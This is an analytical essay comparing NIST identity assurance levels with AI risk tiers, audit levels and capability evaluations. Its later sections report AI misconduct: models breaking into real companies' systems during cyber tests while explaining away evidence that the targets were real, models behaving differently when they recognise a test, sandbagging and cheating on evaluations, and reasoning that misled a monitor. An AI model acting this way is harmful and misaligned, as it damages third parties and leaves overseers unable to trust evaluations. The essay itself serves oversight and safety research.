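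Someone also has to monitor attempts to pass the identity checks. TIGTA found that one user tried to pass the IRS's checks 902 times within 24 hours in July 2014, far above the number that should have counted as unusual. The IRS kept logs but didn't monitor them adequately, and it didn't discover the attack on Get Transcript until ten months later.

To check for unequal treatment, NIST suggests comparing results across groups using data the agency already has, such as age, sex and postcode, and avoiding the collection of more personal information where possible. This protects privacy but could miss the problem with Dingo, which the researchers found only because they had asked participants about their race and skin tone. A study with volunteers may be the better way to find such differences.

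NIST's redress rules require agencies to give people a way to raise problems and have them resolved. Agencies must also protect this process against fraud, because an impostor can complain about a rejection as easily as a real applicant can. Redress should help someone who knows the system rejected her by mistake and pursues the complaint. It does less for someone who gives up halfway, and nothing for a victim who doesn't know that a thief has opened an account in her name.

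NIST also gave IAL1 a new purpose. Under Revision 3, a provider at IAL1 didn't check identity, so an agency had to choose between no check and the full requirements of IAL2. GAO records that Login.gov checked identity cards, records and phone numbers but, after admitting that it didn't meet IAL2, could describe its service only as IAL1. The new IAL1 requires some evidence and is meant for services where a user can see or change limited personal information but can't directly commit fraud or receive a payment without a further offline or manual check. This is an improvement because agencies can ask less of people when less is at stake, but it doesn't help someone who needs a service at IAL2 and can't pass the checks.

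### Whether one IAL2 is like another

Tailoring lets agencies and providers adjust the requirements to their circumstances. It is NIST's most direct answer to the limits of fixed levels, but it can also make the levels less consistent. NIST recommends that organisations keep to the standard requirements for consistency, yet it allows providers to offer different sets of controls. One provider might accept a single weak document and watch new accounts closely for fraud. Another might collect the usual documents but replace the face match with extra checks on the applicant's phone number. If both offer the result as IAL2, agencies are relying on the same label for quite different checks.

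NIST requires a provider to disclose any substitute control in its acceptance statement before agencies connect to its service, so an agency can refuse the substitute or ask for something stronger. But NIST gives no common measure of whether two controls are comparable. The IRS and the panel that reviewed Login.gov disagreed on that question after studying the same service.

Even if NIST banned all substitutes for its standard procedures, IAL2 providers would still differ in accuracy, because some would buy a document checker that accepts 1% of fakes and others one that accepts 10%. Applicants would also still reach IAL2 by different routes. Agencies that couldn't use a required method would have to exclude people or break the rules, perhaps without telling anyone. On balance, it seems better to let agencies tailor the procedures and disclose their changes, provided that they also ask for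 measured error rates.

The work of checking falls mainly on agencies that want to rely on the label. An agency's software can act on the level as soon as it receives it in a login assertion, but someone must already have read the provider's statement and decided whether its IAL2 is good enough. If ten agencies each use three providers that deviate from the standard, that makes 30 reviews, and more whenever a provider changes its controls. A large agency like the IRS has specialists who can do these reviews, but a small agency may have chosen an outside provider because it has none.

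## AI schemes that already use tiers, sorted by what they grade

An agency that relies on an AI product has no shared label to consult. Developers, legislators and auditors have each built their own tiers, so a "3" on one scale does not correspond to a "3" on another. The schemes are easier to compare when sorted by whether they grade harm, the strength of controls or the rigour of evidence. Several grade more than one of these.

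### Capability thresholds

Most leading developers publish a framework that grades harm. Each names a few dangerous capabilities and sets out how the company will respond if a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have followed.

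Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, and others for high-stakes sabotage and automated AI research. The sabotage threshold covers models with wide access to sensitive systems that could interfere with how people train or deploy their successors. A model reaches the research threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

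These definitions keep changing. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that the research threshold means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. In May, it revised the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fifth version in under five months. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to both thresholds. Saying that a model is below a threshold therefore means little without the policy version, just as "IAL1" means little without the revision.

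In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold, although it had not released a model that met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of the company's documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model was below the threshold. In a securities filing the next day, it stated that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner points out that both can be true. But a customer who deploys Mythos 5.2 can't treat the determination about the company as a grade of that model.

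The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite the framework, and in November OpenAI described new requirements for safety cases and for reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

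Google DeepMind's thresholds, called critical capability levels, mark the points at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The September 2025 version of its framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Its approach to models that might undermine human control is more exploratory.

All three companies try to describe the harm before counting the safeguards. The IRS got this order wrong with Get Transcript. But NIST's ratings concern what an intruder could do inside one service, while a capability threshold applies to a model wherever people use it, regardless of what a particular product is allowed to do. The companies also rate each category separately, so a model can be High for biology and below High for cyberattacks. An agency that wants a single harm rating would have to combine the category ratings itself.

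### The European Union's classes

The EU's AI Act grades uses. It bans a few, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and places heavy duties on a list of high-risk uses. It requires some other systems, including chatbots, to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most of the rest alone. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to delay them, to December 2027 for the listed uses.

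If the benefits agency were in Europe, the EU AI Act would class a system that evaluated people's eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. A chatbot that only explained the rules would mostly have to tell people they were talking to a machine. Because the Act grades systems by use, its classes are the closest AI counterpart to NIST's impact assessment, although legislators have already made most of the judgements that NIST leaves to the agency. Providers also have an option a little like NIST's tailoring. They can argue that a listed system isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but they have to document their reasons.

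Providers assess their own conformity for most of the listed high-risk uses. A high-risk classification therefore means that a system must meet stricter legal requirements, but not that anyone independent has confirmed the provider met them.

The EU AI Act has a separate class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The amount of computation is easier to establish than a dangerous capability, but it is only a proxy for one. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power, so a model below the threshold today may be more capable than one that was above it two years ago.

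### Safeguards attached to the thresholds

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the High tier needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical tier also needs them during development. Anthropic used to have more tiers, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it paired with its thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines the ASL Standards as technical and operational measures, so they graded controls, though people often called a model "ASL-2" or "ASL-3" as if the number graded its danger.

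Anthropic's plans for ASL-3, from October 2024, had four layers of protection against misuse:

- access controls suited to each group of users
- filters that check prompts and answers in real time
- slower monitoring that analyses answers in more depth
- procedures for detecting new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly

Some customers, such as safety testers, have good reasons to want looser filters. Anthropic planned to vet these customers and their purposes instead. It called such a substitute a "compensating control", as NIST does.

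Version 3.0 specifies safeguards only for the next capability level, whereas earlier versions specified them for two levels beyond current capabilities. Anthropic had come to see specifying safeguards that far ahead as "overly rigid". It also dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, but kept its ASL-3 protections. According to Williams and Freund, ASL-4 was dropped without ever being clearly defined.

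Anthropic had another reason for the rewrite, which matters for any scheme that ties expensive controls to a harm rating. Crossing a higher threshold would have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. Two weeks before the rewrite, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the old threshold for automating entry-level research, but admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It published a sabotage risk report for the model anyway. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold and the requirement to make an affirmative case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

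Federal agencies have a similar incentive, since a higher rating means a more expensive login. But NIST writes the controls for each level, and an agency that departs from them has to record why. Anthropic writes both its own thresholds and its own safeguards, and Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary. When Anthropic met the research threshold in November, no baseline set of controls applied automatically. For that threshold, version 3.0 committed Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals on a public roadmap, but Anthropic said the roadmap's goals were not hard commitments.

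Williams and Freund were negative about the rewrite at first and became more positive. They argue that being honest about constraints is better than retaining a promise the company wouldn't honor, and they value the new Risk Reports, which also cover some models in internal use. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The rewrite is discouraging as a model for graded controls, though, because Anthropic had gone further with fixed tiers than any other developer and found that it couldn't specify them two steps ahead.

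### Security levels defined by the attacker

Safeguards against misuse do little if someone steals the model's weights and runs them elsewhere. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for weights, each defined by the kind of attacker it would probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One hobbyist, several days, up to $1,000 |
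| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable of those organisations, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

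NIST mostly starts from methods and then describes the attackers they should limit, while RAND starts from the attacker and works back to the methods. If a new technique makes theft easier, a company at RAND's Security Level 3 has to improve its defences to stay there, but nobody has to redefine the level. However, such a level is hard to test directly, because an assessor can't stage a billion-dollar operation to see whether the weights can be stolen. RAND therefore also recommends measures for each level, and in practice an assessor would mostly check those, though they can go out of date like any list of methods.

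The budgets may also become outdated. If AI tools let one person do the work of ten, an attacker with the resources in row 2 could have the abilities in row 3.

Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends security in line with Security Level 2 for several misuse thresholds, and up to Security Level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic now lists Security Level 4 only among its recommendations for the whole industry, but it has committed to keeping its own ASL-3 protections.

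Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard without changing the number. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 14 May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. When Anthropic announced about a week later that it had activated ASL-3, only people who had read a footnote would have known about the change.

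### AI Assurance Levels 1 to 4

The AI Assurance Levels for company audits date from January 2026. They share an abbreviation with NIST's authentication scale by coincidence. Their designers learned of that scale only after finishing most of their paper, so the two fields seem to have arrived at numbered levels of confidence independently. The designers drew mainly on accounting, where auditors give "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, and, for the top level, on the verification of arms control agreements.

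| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Level 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, with filters on or off; some private information about the audited system | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
| AI Assurance Level 2 (moderate) | Months at least | Partial access to the inside of key systems; sample logs, safety cases, incident records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
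| AI Assurance Level 3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AI Assurance Level 4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; short-notice inspections of buildings; several audit teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The designers are very uncertain about the costs, and they assumed that large investments would begin soon when they set the dates for the top two levels. Each level includes the access that the levels below it provide.

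At AI Assurance Level 1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, do limited adversarial testing, read the company's documents and interview key staff. They can find capabilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents, but not capabilities that take sophisticated elicitation, practices that differ from what the documents describe, or anything the company deliberately hides. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

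At AI Assurance Level 2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's evaluations, check that the model they audited is the one customers use, and look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. These checks can reveal negligence, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice. Auditors still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run or a long-running effort to conceal a problem.

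AI Assurance Level 3 is meant to catch most concealment. Auditors follow major decisions as the company makes them, monitor its computing power to detect undisclosed training runs, and can examine anything that worries them. Someone other than the company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body sees the unredacted reports. Level 3 could still miss very sophisticated deception, such as a company tampering with the monitoring system or colluding with others, and hardware compromised before delivery.

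AI Assurance Level 4 is for situations where nobody is willing to trust the company, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Inspectors would arrive unannounced, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They should be able to detect even fairly small hidden training runs, but could still miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

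The scale's most useful feature is that each level comes with a list of what it can't detect. NIST gives relying parties no comparable list of what an assessor may have missed. Such a list matters more for AI than for digital identity, because any user could see that Login.gov lacked face comparison, but a false claim about how a company trained a model may leave no visible trace in the product. On this scale, auditors could reliably look for such a claim only at AI Assurance Level 3 and above.

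The designers recommend AI Assurance Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AI Assurance Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They leave open which systems should need a higher level. There is no track record showing that audits at one level are right more often than audits at the level below. For now, the ranking rests on the plausible reasoning that more access and time should help auditors.

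### Grading a single safeguard

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a ladder for individual controls. Suppose the benefits agency's server refuses to change a claimant's bank details unless she has just logged in again, whatever the AI assistant tells it to do. The control can be at one of four levels:

- **L0, Present:** the rule exists and the agency has it on record.
- **L1, Designed:** a reviewer has confirmed that the rule works outside the model's judgement, that the model has no way around it, and that it fails safely.
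- **L2, Observed:** in tests under stated conditions, the rule met a threshold that the agency had fixed beforehand.
- **L3, Verified:** an independent party has verified the evidence of effectiveness.

The levels are cumulative, and reaching L2 takes more than a clean test. Suppose the agency decides that no more than 1% of improper changes may get through, then makes 100 attempts and sees none succeed. If the true failure rate were 3%, a run of 100 clean attempts would still happen about 5% of the time. The upper bound, at confidence *c* after *n* clean trials, is:

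upper bound = 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*)

At 95% confidence and 100 trials, this gives about 3%, so the rule stays at L1 even though it never failed. The agency needs 299 attempts without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%, and 2,995 to show a rate below 0.1%. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real use, but an attacker's attempts may not meet either assumption.

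Srivastava uses a separate scale to grade who produced the evidence, from I0 (the team that built or operates the system) to I3 (an outside party with no commercial stake in the result). A control that only its own team has measured can't go above L2. But L3 also accepts a check at I2, by an independent unit inside the same organisation, so an outsider hasn't necessarily checked a "Verified" control. If a failure could cause severe or irreversible harm, the control must reach L2, and Srivastava expects L3.

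The AI Assurance Levels bundle independence with duration, access and methods. Grading independence separately is more informative, for the same reason that NIST separated identity from login. Srivastava's ladder still mixes design with testing, since its lower half mostly grades how well the agency designed the control and its upper half how well anyone has tested it. It is also only a proposal. Srivastava demonstrates it on an invented refund agent and hasn't tested whether it leads to better decisions.

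### When the weakest stage decides

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) presents a process that ends in one grade for a whole system. Grade 1 means the assessors had inadequate access. Grade 2 means they had access but the system fell short of baseline industry expectations. Grade 3 means the system met the baseline but hadn't shown best practice, and grade 4 means it followed best practice.

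Assessors first rate 41 items across five stages, from the original purpose of the system to monitoring after launch. They rate each item for both process and outcome, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Each stage then gets a grade from 1 to 4, and the lowest stage decides the result:

overall grade = min over all stages of the stage grade

The same rule applies within a stage, where one "lagging" item limits the grade to 2. The high-water mark in identity risk assessment is similar, but this approach is easier to defend for categories of harm than for a checklist. Kim and colleagues weight all items equally, so poor record-keeping can lower an excellent system's grade as much as having no plan for harm would. The rule does stop a company from averaging away a serious weakness.

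Grade 1 also belongs on a different scale, because it reflects what the assessors could see, while grades 2 to 4 reflect how good the system is. A careful company that withholds one dataset could get a lower grade than a careless one that gives the assessors full access. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, but a buyer can't conclude from the grades alone that a grade 1 system is worse than a grade 2 system.

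Kim and colleagues tried the process on a tool for tagging business documents, which its owner had already decommissioned, and on a system to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people who had worked on or used the systems. The interviews turned up real problems, including a tagging tool designer's account of "building something that no one was asking for". But the researchers didn't collect data, performance results or documentation from either system, so a strict reading of their own rules might have put both at grade 1.

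In interviews, six experts generally thought the process sound and usable. However, one found it less applicable to general-purpose AI, and another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it.

### The warning from Common Criteria

Common Criteria, an international standard from the 1990s for evaluating security products, has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 ("functionally tested") to EAL7 ("formally verified design and tested"). At higher levels, the laboratory examines more of the design, does more testing and asks for more rigorous documents. The vendor usually writes the security target, a separate document that determines what the product has to protect against, regardless of the level.

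Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002, against requirements that assumed a well-managed, non-hostile group of users and only casual or accidental attempts to break in. The evaluation provided fairly rigorous evidence that Windows met those requirements, but almost none that it could resist a determined attacker on the internet. Vendors still advertised the level, and customers often took a higher one to mean a safer product.

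The US scheme, run by the National Security Agency, began moving away from the levels around 2009. Vendors had chosen different targets, so two products at EAL4 might have little in common. Laboratories could reach different judgements, and evaluations were expensive and could take so long that a product was out of date by the end. The scheme now uses protection profiles, which list the requirements and specific tests for one type of product, such as a firewall or a mobile phone. A product either conforms to its profile or doesn't, and receives no EAL in either case. In 2014 the countries that recognise each other's certificates largely followed. They lowered the limit for automatic recognition from EAL4 to EAL2, except for products evaluated against jointly written profiles.

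The EU still has graded certificates based on Common Criteria. It ties the "substantial" and "high" grades to how capable an attacker the evaluators simulate when looking for weaknesses, so buyers learn more about resistance than they would from the volume of paperwork.

Buyers could misread AI Assurance Levels in the same way, since a high level doesn't mean a good result. Anyone who publishes a level should print the finding beside it, along with the claims the auditors examined. The American solution of fixed tests for each type of product would be better still, but experts would have to agree on the tests. Kim and colleagues' interviewees described AI standards that were mostly internal and improvised.

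### Outside assessors inside the companies

The closest thing yet to a deep audit began at Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a six-person team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access than METR.

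METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later. It concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Five days afterwards, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold based on this question. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

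This work doesn't fit neatly on the audit scale. METR's employee-like access seems closer to AI Assurance Level 3 than to the lower levels. But Level 3 also calls for several accredited auditors working over several years, with the whole company in scope, and by early December METR's new arrangement was only seven weeks old. On the one question it studied, METR may have reached something like AI Assurance Level 2. The scale doesn't rate access, scope and duration separately, so any single level would mislead some readers.

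OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An agreed scope fits AI Assurance Level 2, where auditors sample, but not Level 3, where they can look anywhere.

No published audit appears to have claimed an AI Assurance Level. The scale's designers judged in January that some recent assessments were already at Level 1, but that was their own classification. For now, an agency choosing between models has to work out from each report how long the assessors had, what they could see and what the company removed before publication.

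## Why capability evaluations do not yield a level as identity checks do

Even an auditor with full access to a company has to decide what a test result establishes, and this is harder for AI capabilities than for identity. When a provider compares a face with a passport, the applicant either is the person named in the passport or isn't, and later events often show which. The real owner of the name may complain, or the provider may find the same face on another account. Researchers can therefore measure how often each product is wrong, as the Department of Homeland Security did when it tested face matching on volunteers whose identities it knew.

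Developers often use a capability evaluation to support the claim that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. That claim covers every attempt anyone might make, with any prompt, tool, budget or further training. If *p(e)* is the model's chance of success when someone uses method *e*, the quantity that matters is:

capability = max over all possible methods *e* of *p(e)*

Testers can only estimate a model's best performance under the methods they tried, and its true capability may be higher. One genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that these testers didn't get the model to do it.

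Identity assurance has a similar problem. Nobody can show that no forger will ever beat a provider's checks, and NIST sets no maximum error rate for forged media. But most applicants aren't forgers, and a provider earns its level by carrying out listed steps, without having to show that it can't be fooled. A claim that a model cannot do something does require showing that no attempt to make the model do it will succeed.

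### How hard the testers tried

A model can fail a test for reasons other than inability. The testers may have written a poor prompt, withheld a useful tool or stopped too early. The test may also be faulty, as OpenAI found when it examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems widely used to compare models.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and failure on a flawed problem is very little evidence of a model's limits. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution and rejected other correct ones. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%,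 the tests checked for features that the description hadn't requested.

The audit also shows why persistence matters. To find out whether models had memorised the problems, OpenAI had one model question others over 15 turns and adjust its approach after each answer. A tester who asked only one question might have missed some of what this procedure recovered. Testers looking for dangerous abilities may also miss some if they give up too early, and they too must decide when to stop.

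Longer testing costs money, and a developer that pays for its own tests benefits from stopping early, because a low result spares it expensive safeguards. Two developers could report that their models failed the same test after very different amounts of effort, and the result alone wouldn't show the difference.

### How a benchmark wears out

To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI asked three experts to review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, and it kept 500. It released the set in August 2024. In February 2026 it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers stop too.

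The two reasons were faulty tests and leaked answers. The tasks came from public software projects, which AI developers also use as training data. OpenAI examined one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

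The audit also implies a limit on honest scores. About 82 problems were flawed (59.4% of 138), or 16.4% of the full set, so a model that solved every fair problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and this slow progress may have reflected flaws in the test rather than limits in the models.

Leaked answers ruined knowledge-based identity questions by letting impostors pass. In capability testing, leaked answers make a model look more able than it is, which means a false alarm for a safety threshold. Faulty tests are a worse problem for a "cannot do" claim, because they make a model look less able than it is and so give false reassurance. Leaks are also dangerous in tests of good behaviour, because a model that has trained on similar scenarios may look safer than it is.

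OpenAI's main remedy is to write new tests privately. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model on the answers. NIST doesn't need this secrecy because a provider that knows an assessor will look for two identity documents can still pass only by collecting both. An AI standard could publish the rules for building and running a test, but many of the questions would have to stay secret.

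### Test conditions in the 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Testers can also be wrong about the conditions of their own test. Before releasing a model, Anthropic runs capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It switches off the safeguards against cyberattacks for these tests to see what the model can do. In some exercises built by an outside partner, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access when it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the partner as Irregular and reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies.

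In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also entered other parties' systems.

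Anthropic took a long time to find all of this. After OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three cases on 30 July. That search missed a set of transcripts, so Anthropic didn't find the Opus 4.6 case, from January, until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic also changed its interpretation. Its July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the cases as closer to operational failures, in which the models apparently believed their targets were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had also behaved badly by explaining away evidence that the internet was real and pursuing their task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that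 the targets were real, the model carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had originally stopped once it realised its surroundings were real, but it continued the attack in most of the replays, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

A certificate issued before July would have described these as tests in an isolated environment, and its readers couldn't have known that this was wrong, because the evidence of an open internet connection was in the logs, where it was easy to miss. Anthropic's other pre-release checks had also given no sign of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

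The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If 21% was the true rate and runs were independent, a tester who ran the exercise five times would have had a 31% chance of seeing no such actions (0.79⁵ ≈ 0.31).

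### Models that recognise a test

A face-matching product processes a laboratory volunteer the same way it processes a customer, but a language model can act differently if it infers that it is being tested. It may behave better because it expects to be watched, or worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

Anthropic tried to reproduce the Mythos 5 incident in simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of its 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic couldn't tell how far the rates would carry over to real systems. The absolute rates are also uncertain because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar situations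 arise in ordinary use.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK government's institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. More realistic tests would help to settle this, but the most realistic test of an attack would take place on the real internet and put real organisations at risk.

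A model might also deliberately do badly on a capability test. METR looked for this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it detected many cases of cheating. METR then had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist", which raised METR's confidence that the results weren't misleading.

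These checks are sensible, but they rely on the model's reasoning being candid and the developer's answers being accurate. Models don't always write down everything that affects what they do, and what they do write can mislead a reviewer. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was removed.

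### From a score to a harm

Suppose that testers have measured a capability perfectly. They still don't know how much harm it will cause. Srivastava divides the expected loss from a system's failures into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm

Suppose the benefits agency's assistant makes a serious error in 1% of requests, the agency's controls miss 5% of those errors, and each missed error costs $400. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.05 × $400, or 20 cents per request. A second assistant makes twice as many errors, but the controls miss only 1% of them. Its expected loss is 8 cents per request, although its test score is worse. Testing the model alone measures only the error rate. Srivastava's formula also leaves out deliberate misuse, where the harm depends on who the attackers are and what else they need to succeed.

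Scores may not carry over to ordinary work either. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, as the length of task, in human expert time, that a model should complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons based on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark figures are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam is a critic of forecasts of very fast progress, and the benchmark figures are estimates converted from a different index, so the conversion may account for part of the gap. Even so, a gap of that size is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a prediction about real projects.

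Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. A high coding score may therefore overstate the danger of a plan that depends on judgement and understate the danger of one that depends mostly on code.

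### Thresholds without an agreed unit

A threshold needs a unit. When NIST limits false matches to one in 10,000, it is clear what counts as an error, and a rate of two in 10,000 is twice as bad. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such scale. A higher benchmark score usually means a better model, but equal increases in score don't necessarily reflect equal increases in ability. Five extra points might make little difference or might make a new kind of attack possible.

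Time horizons are expressed in hours, a familiar unit, but difficulty does not rise evenly with time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each multiplication of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, while outside that range difficulty rose almost in a straight line. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

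The hours are uncertain too, because they depend on how long people take, which varies. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Analysts' choices also matter more as models approach the top of the task set. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

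Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a regulator had set a limit of 20 hours, the best estimate would have put the model well below it, but the interval would have extended to more than three times the limit. By contrast, an assessor can say with confidence whether a login used one factor or two.

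### A one-year certificate and a tenfold rise

Identity certificates often last about a year, which is reasonable because a person keeps the same identity from one January to the next. The capabilities of the newest AI models change much faster. Their time horizons on METR's tasks have recently been doubling about every 3.6 months. Over *t* months, the horizon of the newest models therefore grows by a factor of:

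growth = 2^(*t* ÷ 3.6)

Over 12 months this is an increase of 2^3.33, or about tenfold. At this rate, METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 would rise to about 120 hours, or three working weeks, for the newest models a year later. Newsroom America reports that METR's original plot showed a slower doubling, every four months, which would make the annual increase eightfold. The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by less than 10%, which would put the annual increase between eightfold and thirteenfold. The tenfold figure applies to tasks like METR's, which are mostly software, and not to AI ability in general.

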